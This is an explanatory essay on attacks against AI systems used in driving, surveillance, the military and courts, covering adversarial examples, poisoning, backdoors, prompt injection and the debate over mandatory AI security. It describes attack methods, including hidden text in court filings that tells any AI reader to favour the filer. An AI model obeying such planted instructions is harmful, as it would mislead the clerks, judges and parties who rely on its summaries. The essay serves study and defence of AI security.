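# Attacks on AI used in driving, surveillance, the military and the courts, and the case for defending it

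## How AI systems are attacked, and where public bodies rely on them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make AI systems fail by manipulating their inputs or the data they learn from, and how the systems' owners can prevent it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the field's best-known case. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image model then labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. The experiment shows that cheap stickers on a street sign can control a model's output from many distances and angles. It does not show that a car would have driven through the junction, because the researchers attacked a model they had trained themselves, gave it hand-cropped pictures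 and did not connect it to a vehicle.

### How small changes add up

An image model receives a photograph as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. It multiplies those numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. It repeats this over many layers. The last layer produces one score for each possible label, and the model outputs the label with the highest score. A program sets the weights during training by running the model on thousands of examples with known answers and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. The finished model therefore identifies stop signs by whatever arithmetic separated them from other signs in the training pictures, rather than by a rule that a stop sign is a red octagon.

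An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Let f be the model, x an input that f labels correctly, and e a limit on the size of the alteration. The attacker looks for a change d such that

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

The double bars mean "the size of". Researchers measure size in several ways, including the largest change to any single number, the overall distance between the two inputs, and the count of numbers that differ. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "speed limit 45". The limit e is meant to ensure that the altered picture still shows the same thing to a person. It is only a rough way to do this, and it fits the stop-sign stickers badly, since anyone could see them. The stickers disguised the attack by looking like graffiti.

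Why should a small change matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs no neural network, just a single weighted sum. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. The attacker may move each input by at most 0.03, which for a pixel is about eight of the 255 steps between black and white. Wherever the weight is positive the attacker moves the input up, and wherever it is negative, down. Every one of these moves now pushes the score in the same direction, by 0.0003 on average, and the total is

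e × m × n = 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3,

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. A shift of 3 is large. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a move from −1.5 to 1.5 takes that probability from 18% to 82%. Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing, because the pushes would mostly cancel and leave a total of a few hundredths. The number of inputs matters just as much: with 100 of them instead of 10,000, the worst-case shift would be 0.03.

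Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed a much larger change to each pixel, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits. As a shortcut for neural networks, they worked out whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the error on that image, then changed all the pixels accordingly in one step. On GoogLeNet, a large image network, a step too small for people to notice changed the label.

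Researchers still dispute whether this arithmetic is the real reason neural networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it was, because engineers build networks largely from linear parts, which are easier to train, and because a method that treats the whole network as one weighted sum reliably fools it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the premise directly. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear inside each. If the near-linear explanation is right, an image and its altered copy should lie in much the same linear region. The test found many regions between them, more than along random directions.

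In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in pictures that predict the label well but that people cannot perceive and a tiny change can flip. They argue that a model trained only for accuracy will use these patterns. As evidence, they showed that pictures containing only such patterns are enough to train a model that classifies well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes the same experiment but disputes their conclusion.

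A newer proposal traces the weakness to how networks store what they learn. A network represents more patterns than it has room to keep separate, so the patterns overlap, and changing one can disturb others. This overlap is known as superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, call it at least one cause of the weakness. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that it is sufficient to produce the weakness in artificial settings, and they offer the idea as a complement to the older explanations. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect it to the account of Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy network with 20 dimensions for 100 patterns, training on altered inputs led the network to drop exactly the 70 patterns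 that the experimenter had made faint. The network was very small and only reconstructed made-up numbers, so the result may not carry over to a model that recognises pedestrians.

If the fragile patterns carry real information, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, a buyer who wants a model that ignores them should expect it to be somewhat less accurate.

### The kinds of attack

The usual reference for classifying these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts them by when in the model's life the attacker intervenes and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The March 2025 edition is still the latest listed on NIST's website. Some of the attacks it covers aim to make a system unusable or to extract private data, but for a car, a watchlist or a bail hearing, the main worry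 is a wrong output.

An **evasion attack** changes the input to a model in use, without changing the model itself. The stop sign is one example. In another, researchers printed a pattern on eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or be identified as someone else.

A **poisoning attack** comes earlier and corrupts the data or the process from which the model learns. If an army regularly retrained a vehicle-recognition model on fresh drone footage, an enemy who knew this could manipulate what the drones filmed. For example, it could drive around real launchers disguised as farm trucks until the model learned to label them as trucks. That case is hypothetical, but Vassilev and colleagues describe the same weakness in industrial plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on live sensor data. An intruder can feed in false readings during retraining so that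 the detector later misses a real attack.

Poisoning can also plant a **backdoor**, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have done this to face recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings as the triggers. The attacker must first plant the backdoor, then wear the trigger in front of the camera. Without the trigger, the model can perform normally, so an accuracy test on ordinary faces may not detect the backdoor. Backdoors are a particular concern for public bodies that buy models rather than build them, because a backdoor in a supplier's model can survive the buyer's own further training.

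**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models, which read and write text. A language model receives its instructions and its material as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore place text where the model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a court clerk might ask a model to summarise a long filing that contains a sentence, invisible on the printed page, about what the summary should leave out. The attack requires no mistake by the clerk, who may never notice it. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have used injected text to produce false summaries and to suppress sources.

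**Sensor spoofing** feeds a sensor false physical signals, such as light or radio pulses. NIST's index of attacks has no entry for it, since the attack targets the measuring device rather than the learned model. A self-driving car may carry a lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. An attacker who fires well-timed pulses back at the lidar can make it detect an obstacle on an empty road. The result may then be wrong even if every later calculation is correct. The common remedy is sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor so that a camera or radar can correct the lidar.

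All of these attacks differ from crimes that people commit *with* AI. A fraudster who clones a voice to trick a grandmother uses AI to deceive a person, whereas an attack on AI deceives the machine. The same tool can serve both purposes. A deepfake video sent to a newspaper would be a forgery, but the same video used to fool an automated identity check is an evasion attack. During the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks the identity of benefit claimants for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, held up pictures of others or used deepfakes.

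### What the attacker knows, and what the attack changes

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights. Eykholt and colleagues assumed this level of knowledge, arguing that someone who owns a car can study its systems and reconstruct a close copy of the model inside. This argument is reasonable for a mass-market car but weaker for a military model that never leaves a closed network.

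In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can often submit inputs and see the outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That is a small number for an online service, but someone who wonders whether he is on a police watchlist cannot test a thousand photographs against it.

An attacker may not need access to the target model, because an adversarial example built on one model often works against another, even one with a different design and different training data. The attacker can do all the work on a substitute. Attacks usually lose some of their effect when they transfer. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit-reading network misread 89.4% of the examples built for that kind of network, and 40.9% of those built on another network with different training. The lower rate may be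 too low for someone who needs to fool a camera once, on a particular day, but it is plenty for someone who can try repeatedly at no risk.

All these percentages measure model-level success, which means that the attack fools the model. System-level success means that the attack changes what the whole vehicle, camera network or procedure does. This can be harder to achieve because the system may use a detector, which has to find and label the objects in a whole scene and is harder to fool than a classifier, which labels a cropped image of one object. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the sticker attack failed against the detectors of the day. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) also records this failure, though Eykholt and colleagues later reported an improved version that fooled one detector. A vehicle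 would probably also compare several video frames before it acted, so the error has to persist. Other sensors, the map and, in some settings, a person who looks at the result can also stop the attack.

Radanliev, Santos and Maple argue in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026) that, for this reason, security research should judge whole systems. They add that errors can grow as they pass from perception to decision to action. The framework is sensible, but their experiments cover only two standard attacks on two image classifiers, so the claim about growing errors is based on their reading of other people's work.

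Crude methods can also defeat a whole system without any of the mathematics above. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's face check, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Laboratory tests that use only small, carefully computed changes would not have covered his method.

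### Where the systems are in use

Driving is the sector where public bodies have the least control over AI. They license cars and put up road signs, but private companies build and run most of the AI systems. By 2025, Alphabet's Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several US cities with nobody at the wheel, and Baidu ran a similar service in China. Far more people ride in ordinary cars that use AI to hold a lane, read speed signs or brake for obstacles. A car may hit an obstacle that its software missed, or brake hard for one that does not exist and be hit from behind. Such errors also put other people on the road at risk, and nobody has more than a few seconds to correct them.

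In surveillance, the police usually operate the system and a private supplier usually provides the model. London's Metropolitan Police, for example, park camera vans in busy streets and compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Investigators, who have more time, also compare faces from recorded footage with databases of photographs. If the model misses a match, a wanted person walks past. A false match can lead officers to stop somebody who has done nothing, and the harm depends on whether they check the match themselves before acting.

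Armed forces use AI mainly to sort imagery, because they collect more than their analysts could watch. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage, and the resulting tools now help staff find and rank possible targets. A wrong output can lead staff to strike the wrong people or overlook a real threat. Unlike attackers in the other sectors, those in this one may be states with laboratories, money and years to prepare. Because the systems are secret, outsiders can say very little about their error rates.

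Courts use two quite different kinds of system that are both called AI. In many parts of the United States, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receives a score for the risk that the person will miss a hearing or be arrested again. This score often comes from a short formula based on age and criminal record, so an attacker would have to change the records themselves. Language models that summarise, translate or transcribe are more exposed, because any party who files a document supplies part of their input. A judge still signs the order and a higher court can reverse it, but a wrongly detained defendant remains in jail while waiting for that decision.

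## The view that these systems need a security regime of their own

Some researchers and officials think that ordinary computer security cannot protect systems like these. They want governments to write separate security rules for AI and to make the most important users follow them. The fullest statement of this view is the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its author, Marcus Comiter, was then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, where the Belfer Center studies security policy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

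1. Attacks exploit the way models learn, so developers cannot patch the weakness as they would patch a bug.
2. An attacker may not need to break into anything, and the attack can be a physical object.
3. Many systems share data or models, so one compromise can spread.
4. The victims may never notice an attack.
5. Firms spend too little on security unless someone makes them.
6. Regulators should therefore make protection compulsory for government uses of AI, for companies that sell AI to government, and for private uses where an attack would endanger the public.

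He would leave it optional for low-risk uses, so as not to hold up a fast-moving field.

### A weakness without a patch

Programmers can fix a mistake in ordinary software by finding the faulty line, correcting it and sending out an update. A model that stickers can fool has no such line to correct, because it learned its patterns from a limited set of pictures, and an attacker can always invent a variation that the set did not contain.

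Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares vulnerabilities in AI models to hardware flaws, which are notoriously hard to repair. He adds that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it. To show how easy attacks are, he started with a photograph of a university building that a common image model labelled a castle, with 85.8% confidence. After changes that people would struggle to see, the model was 99.9% confident that it showed a triceratops. He and his colleagues made many versions in one afternoon, none with more than 20 lines of code. They had an exact copy of the model, which an attacker may not have.

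In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, trace the difficulty to a more basic problem: operators cannot be sure what a system has learned, even when they know what they set it to learn. They conclude that defenders can reduce these vulnerabilities but not eliminate them.

AI falls far below normal security standards. Attackers succeed in roughly half of their attempts even against models hardened with the best current methods, according to Siva Kumar and Anderson in *AI Security* (2023), an excerpt from their book on such attacks. They contrast this with the standard that David Evans, a computer security professor, sets for operating systems, which is odds of less than 1 in 400 million. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because researchers who test a model usually know its weights, whereas the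 operating-system figure is closer to the odds of a blind guess. Even so, only an enormous correction would close the gap.

### Attacks without a break-in

Computer security teams usually define a breach as unauthorised access to a system. Putting a sticker on a road sign involves no such access, so the usual alarms don't detect it. Keeping the training data secret may not help much either. Comiter imagines an air force that trains a model to recognise enemy aircraft by their radar signatures and guards the data perfectly. The enemy can still record the signatures of its own aircraft, train a substitute model and use it to develop an attack.

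The Belfer Center report acknowledges that ordinary security still helps protect AI systems, because many attacks become easier once someone has stolen the data or the model, and good conventional defences make such thefts harder. This leaves open whether AI needs a separate regime or a larger version of the existing one. Waltzman and Szayna lean towards enlarging the existing one. They would extend the incident-response teams that governments and firms have run since the late 1980s and hire people who understand models. But they also want enforceable standards wherever public safety is at stake.

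The danger from sharing is clearest in the armed forces. Military images are expensive to collect and label, so branches have good reason to reuse them. An enemy who corrupts a shared dataset may corrupt every model later trained on it, and an enemy who steals it can prepare attacks on all those models. Buyers who rely on one commercial supplier's model run a similar risk, though Comiter acknowledges that a specialist supplier can afford better protection than its customers could. He also observes that self-driving car companies mostly build their own systems, which limits how far one attack can spread.

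A careful enemy would keep a working attack unnoticed by saving it for a moment of extreme importance. Until then the system would perform normally, and its owners would have no reason to doubt it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019), a policy brief for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, also points out that even a visible failure is hard to interpret. The owners have to tell an attack from a developer's mistake and then trace the attack to its source. If someone sticks patches on a road to misdirect cars, it may be impossible to prove who did it.

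This reasoning fits some sectors better than others. When a police camera fails to match a face, or software labels a missile launcher as a truck, the error leaves no trace. A car crash leaves evidence, and investigators will look for the cause. Where attacks can stay hidden, a short list of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare and no evidence that they are common.

### Why firms and police forces might not protect themselves

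Comiter thinks companies are unable or unwilling to deal with security problems unless regulators penalise neglect, and he points to their record with internet-connected household devices. He does not set out the economics, but the standard version is simple. Let c be the cost of a protective measure and r the amount by which it lowers the probability of a harmful attack. Let F be the loss that such an attack would cause the firm, and O the loss to everyone else. A firm that considers only its own accounts will pay for the measure if

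r × F > c,

whereas society as a whole gains from it if

r × (F + O) > c.

Suppose a security measure costs $500,000 and lowers the probability of an attack by one percentage point, and an attack would cost the firm $10 million and other people $90 million. The firm would save only $100,000 on average, less than the measure costs, so it does nothing, even though society as a whole would save $1 million. The firm has even less reason to act if buyers cannot tell a secure model from an insecure one, because a careful supplier then cannot charge more.

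The gap between the total harm from an attack and the firm's own loss depends on who pays for the harm. If courts make a carmaker compensate the people its cars injure, much of their loss becomes the firm's, and the firm has a reason to act without any new rule. The gap is probably wider with face recognition, since the person whom officers stop by mistake is not the supplier's customer.

There is some evidence of underinvestment, but it is thin. The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it on AI and defence. The commission wrote in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* (2021) that, with rare exceptions, engineers had treated protection as an afterthought. It cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample is small, and the answers may partly reflect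 a lack of good tools to buy. Herpig concedes that digital technology has spread very successfully despite its dire security, and he finds it hard to predict whether AI will be different.

The argument for compulsion also has an internal tension. If nobody can fix the weakness, r is close to zero, and a law that forces firms to try would cost money and protect no one. Comiter answers that his programme covers much more than the model, including whether to use AI for a task at all, how to guard the data and what to do after an attack. He asks for reasonable efforts rather than immunity to attack. Lohn expects little protection from defences inside the model and more from backup components and people who can intervene. If he is right, regulators should judge the whole vehicle or procedure, because a rule that covered only the model would miss most of the available benefit.

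Some sectors could manage without a rule better than others. The Belfer Center report describes armed forces as facing more capable attackers. Enemies will capture drones with the models still on board and will try to steal the other models. But armed forces routinely plan for enemies, and they have classified networks, their own security experts and enough buying power to demand secure products.

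Most US police departments have none of these advantages. They are small, buy ready-made products from many different suppliers, and often keep their data on poorly secured systems. A single department is too small a customer to insist on better security. Comiter therefore suggests that federal bodies coordinate purchasing and security standards for them, and that the Justice Department could make compliance a condition of its grants.

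His own model for the programme, the PCI security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, supports this contrast. Card companies impose those rules largely by contract, which works because no shop wants to lose the right to take cards. A defence ministry could use its contracts in much the same way, but a town police department would need either a law or a larger buyer to act for it.

Although the military can demand security, and Comiter considered it the better prepared institution, in 2019 and 2021 it had mostly not applied its security habits to AI. Waltzman and Szayna point out that the Pentagon gave the team behind Project Maven no explicit mandate to work out how to detect and counter deception. NSCAI likewise found no uniform effort to test and assure AI across the US national security agencies.

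His report mentions courts only briefly. Outsiders need a bail algorithm's data and methods to check whether it is fair, but an attacker would find the same material useful, so he proposes giving access to a trusted auditor instead of publishing everything. Herpig goes further and lists criminal justice, border control and video surveillance as prime targets because so much depends on the decisions these systems produce. On national security as a whole, he says that designers until recently assumed little or no interference, although a state's systems may face the most powerful armed forces in the world. He also warns of chain reactions, in which one compromised model could pass wrong results to others that act on them automatically. He infers this risk from how people connect these systems and doesn't show it happening. Requiring a person to approve certain decisions would break the chain.

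### From a taped sign to a paralysed city

Comiter makes the boldest claim at the start of his report, where he imagines a terrorist putting $1.50 worth of tape on stop signs so that self-driving cars mistake them for green lights. He writes that this would cause an accident at one quiet junction, but would cripple the whole transport system if done at the largest junctions of the major cities.

Comiter's source for the tape is the sticker experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, whose model was not connected to a car and classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign, not a green light. For tape to bring a city to a halt, cars would also have to act on the wrong label. The same tape would have to work on different companies' models, although Comiter says those companies build separate systems. Automated cars would have to make up much of the traffic, since human drivers would still stop. The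 largest city junctions would also have to rely on stop signs, but they generally have traffic lights.

Lohn agrees with Comiter about the underlying weakness but doubts that misreading a sign would even lead to a crash. An altered stop sign does damage only if the car then drives into a busy junction. The car might still stop because it expects junctions to have stop signs, because its lasers pick up crossing traffic, or because other cars are stopping.

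The accident at the quiet junction is easier to believe. Suppose the tape always fools the model, other cues stop the car nine times in ten, and crossing traffic is in the way one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but they imply a collision on one pass in 100. The tape stays up, so the risk builds, and over 100 passes the probability of at least one collision is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The calculation assumes that each pass is independent of the others, which is doubtful. The danger depends mainly on what else a car relies on. All 100 cars may stop safely if each carries a map that marks the stop sign, but the first may crash if none has any backup.

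Comiter's other evidence about cars is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. By his account, the software had failed to detect a person in the road. He argues that an attack would produce this same kind of failure and treats the crash as a warning of what attackers could achieve. But nobody attacked the car, and he concedes that it is unclear whether anything about the pedestrian's appearance caused the error. The crash shows that a failure in a self-driving system can kill, but it is weak evidence that an outsider could cause such a failure on purpose, in a chosen place, without access to the car.

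Waltzman and Szayna do something similar. They describe a US tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, so its crews shoot at their own side and six soldiers die. They based the story on a real event, but the tanks in that event had no such system, and people made the mistake themselves.

The case for compulsory protection can be made without the example of a paralysed city. The market argument requires only a harm, such as a wrongful arrest, that falls mainly on people other than the system's buyer and seller, and a measure that reduces that harm at reasonable cost.

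### How the forecasts have fared

Comiter predicted that tools would soon let amateurs carry out attacks. This was nearly true for digital pictures by the end of 2020, when Lohn could freely download the methods and run them on a free online service. Lohn expected attacks to become common. Attacks on identity checks already were, with ID.me counting more than 80,000 attempts in half a year. Those attempts used masks and borrowed photographs, though, which are very different from the digital methods in Lohn's triceratops example.

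Comiter also expected attackers to target the filters that social networks use to remove banned content, and they did, again by simple means. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe a Facebook group that promoted the drug ivermectin and got past the filters by calling it "ivm" or "horse paste". They also describe a case from 2016, three years before Comiter wrote, in which internet users taught a Microsoft chatbot to repeat racist abuse and the company withdrew it within 16 hours.

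His forecast for the roads has proved the least accurate. No one has stopped a city's traffic with tape, and neither he nor Lohn cites a crash that someone caused by altering a sign. The nearest case in Lohn's primer is a demonstration in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla swerve. In its 2021 report on national defence, NSCAI insisted that the threat was "not hypothetical", but it was referring to attacks on commercial systems.

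The commissioners had asked for a national framework for AI assurance and for dedicated teams to attack the government's own systems before an enemy did. Congress responded by funding testing, and by 2023 the Defense Department had a chief of AI assurance. But Siva Kumar and Anderson judged that year that very few public bodies or companies had invested in securing AI, although agencies from the Defense Department to the tax service had taken up the call to adopt it.

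## The view that the danger is overstated

Organisations that spend little on securing AI may have judged the risk correctly. Several researchers who study these attacks accept that models are easy to fool but doubt that criminals and enemies will bother with the methods in academic papers while simpler ones work.

### Limits that real attackers ignore

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature on defences and found that well over fifty papers set the attacker the same artificial task. The attacker receives a picture chosen at random and may alter it only slightly, within a fixed limit on the size of the change (‖d‖ ≤ e). They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to work under that restriction, but found no convincing example.

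Real attackers usually choose which image or other input to start from, and they don't mind if people notice the changes. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, because his viewers want him to succeed. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a plate that only software misreads, since a person may review the photograph. He would rather hide the plate from people too.

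Gilmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the stop sign. Making the stickers took skill, and they might not work on another company's model. Anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which defeats every model from every angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so carmakers already have to build cars that cope with a missing one. The comparison isn't exact, because a car that reads the sign as "45" gets a wrong instruction as well as missing the right one. Still, anyone who fears the stickers has to explain why an attacker would choose them.

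Defences built for the artificial task can fail badly outside it. The group tested the best available defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence under the usual limit, but it failed on every picture when the group changed only the background, which left every digit readable to people. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, using no knowledge of the model, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

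Many of these defences also make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues think this should count as a loss of security, because an attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models, so a model with a few predictable errors may be more dangerous than one with many scattered errors. He judged whether a defence was worthwhile by how often attackers would be present. In one comparison, a defence was worth its loss of accuracy only if they were present at least 7.1% of the time.

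### When hardening a model pays

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that hardening costs, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that an attack fools the hardened model no more often than a normal input does. If all errors cost the same, hardening pays only when

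z < A × p.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, a hardened version can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse overall than the original. This leaves out training, which the researchers say can easily require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the hardened model. They advise most companies to change the system around the model instead.

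The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. If a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, their equation gives

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp).

With k = 10, the acceptable loss in the same example rises to about 8.7 points. But it falls when attacks are rare. If one road sign in a million has been tampered with, and each such case does a thousand times the usual harm, the acceptable loss is less than a tenth of a point.

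The formula suits a bank that faces steady fraud better than it suits an army, because p is an average over time. If an enemy saves an attack for the first day of a war, p stays at zero for years, then rises sharply on the day when errors do the most harm.

### What attackers do instead

Most of the attacks in academic papers use a gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how much a small change would increase the model's error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers in practice don't use it. Their team included people from Meta and the security company Norton, and much of their evidence comes from industry.

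Apruzzese and colleagues conducted the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues cite. They count some 9,000 pages that a commercial detector could not confidently classify in July 2022, while Vassilev and colleagues give the figure as 4,600. Most of these pages were hard to classify simply because they looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

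In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to finish, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing rather than on machine-learning methods. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, and by that measure the slower team was more efficient. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

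Real systems also make it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which use no machine learning, and the first ones block attempts made in bulk. The detector also delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which part of the system stopped him. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks said to need fewer than 1,000 queries work less well against commercial cloud services than published figures suggest, because researchers made common mistakes in measuring them.

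*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intruders, repeats the claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, so it adds no independent support. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) draws a different lesson from the phishing pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' work: criminals do evade machine-learning detectors, using their knowledge of phishing.

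Both readings are right. Attackers may rarely compute gradients, but that doesn't mean they leave AI alone. If gradient-based attacks are rare, that weakens the case for hardening models against tiny, carefully computed changes much more than it weakens the case for protecting AI systems.

### Going through the software

Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that breaking into the software around a model is often more practical than fooling the model mathematically. They point to more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public library of downloadable models. In late 2022, attackers also published a fake component for PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models. The component stole files and user details from the machines that installed it.

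Neither attack made a model mislabel anything, although an intruder with such access could alter a model or its output. The comparison also assumes that the attacker can get into the system, which an attack with stickers does not require. Smith and Ingram find that standard assessments often overlook the parts of a system specific to AI, so they do not conclude that ordinary security is enough.

### The record of real attacks

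The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and, in early 2023, reported finding no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs a catalogue of attacks called ATLAS. It held 42 "real-world" case studies in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, but this is not a count of crimes. "Real-world" means that the target was a working product. The attacker may have been a security researcher or a hired tester, and an early list of cases, the *Case Studies Page*, includes work by both. In one case, MITRE's own staff fooled a commercial face identification service, and PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* labels the attack an exercise.

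There have been two confirmed attempts to manipulate AI used in courts, both in 2026 and both unsuccessful. In May, a Brazilian labour court found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction to its AI in white text on a white page. The courts' system, Galileu, flagged the text before the model processed it, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, and the judge fined the lawyers about $16,000. They didn't need the hidden instruction because the other side never answered the claim and lost by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

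In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid instructions in several filings for any AI reading them to agree with him. The courts there do not run AI over filings, so no AI followed them. He called it an "audit", and after a warning he hid a greeting and a link to a *Nosferatu* video, according to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can't Secretly Rig It*. The greeting and link look like a prank, but he had first asked for a favourable result, and in August the judge punished the attempt by making him file on paper.

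The better-known cases from the other sectors are of a different kind:

| Case | Sector | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a Brazilian filing | Courts | Attack, stopped by screening |
| Hidden text in Connecticut filings | Courts | Attack, with no AI to receive it |
| Tencent researchers make a Tesla swerve | Driving | Test |
| Uber car kills a pedestrian in Tempe | Driving | Accident |
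| Outsider gains access to the code of Clearview AI, a face recognition company | Surveillance | Researcher's discovery of a software flaw |
| Tank crews fire on their own side | Military | Invented story, based on a human error |

There are therefore two confirmed attacks in the courts and none in the other three sectors. The zeros are provisional because the database search is more than three years old and covered only one kind of attack, and because armed forces have good reason to keep quiet about any deception they discover.

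The most expensive known case lies just outside the four sectors. MITRE reports losses of more than $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. Like the frauds against ID.me, it shows that criminals will attack a public body's AI when they can profit. Nobody profits directly from making a stranger's car miss a stop sign, which may explain some of the difference between the sectors.

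### What a missing record can prove

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove the claim in their paper's title. In their conference poster, they call the task a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody could reasonably supply, and ask for research into how investigators could recognise adversarial examples afterwards. Investigators would also need records to examine. According to PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, one attack on a phishing detector was discovered because the examples were in the logs. If a camera system deleted every face it failed to match, investigators would have no images to check.

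How much silence proves depends on the chance that an attack becomes known. Suppose N attacks take place, and each has a probability q that its victim both recognises it and makes it public. The probability that nobody hears of any is

(1 − q)^N.

If q, the chance that an attack becomes known, is 1%, then 50 attacks would all stay unknown 61% of the time, while if q is 50%, five attacks would all stay unknown only 3% of the time. These values are invented, but q is probably higher for car crashes than for missed faces or military targeting, so the absence of known attacks is much more reassuring for car crashes. Court filings are unusual because the hidden text stays in the file, where someone can search for it years later. The two known attempts both failed, and a successful one might remain unnoticed in a closed case.

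Sceptics can fairly reply that hidden attacks do not justify an expensive programme if nobody can show that they exist. The possibility that attacks may be going undetected is a stronger reason to keep better logs than to harden every model.

### Attacks that vandalism cannot replace

Subtly altering a stop sign may be easier to deny than knocking it down, and may work for longer before anyone notices, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. Human drivers will notice a sign lying on the ground, and a passer-by can report it. An altered sign that just looks scruffy could stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars. A state that wants to cause harm without provoking retaliation would value this subtlety far more than a vandal would.

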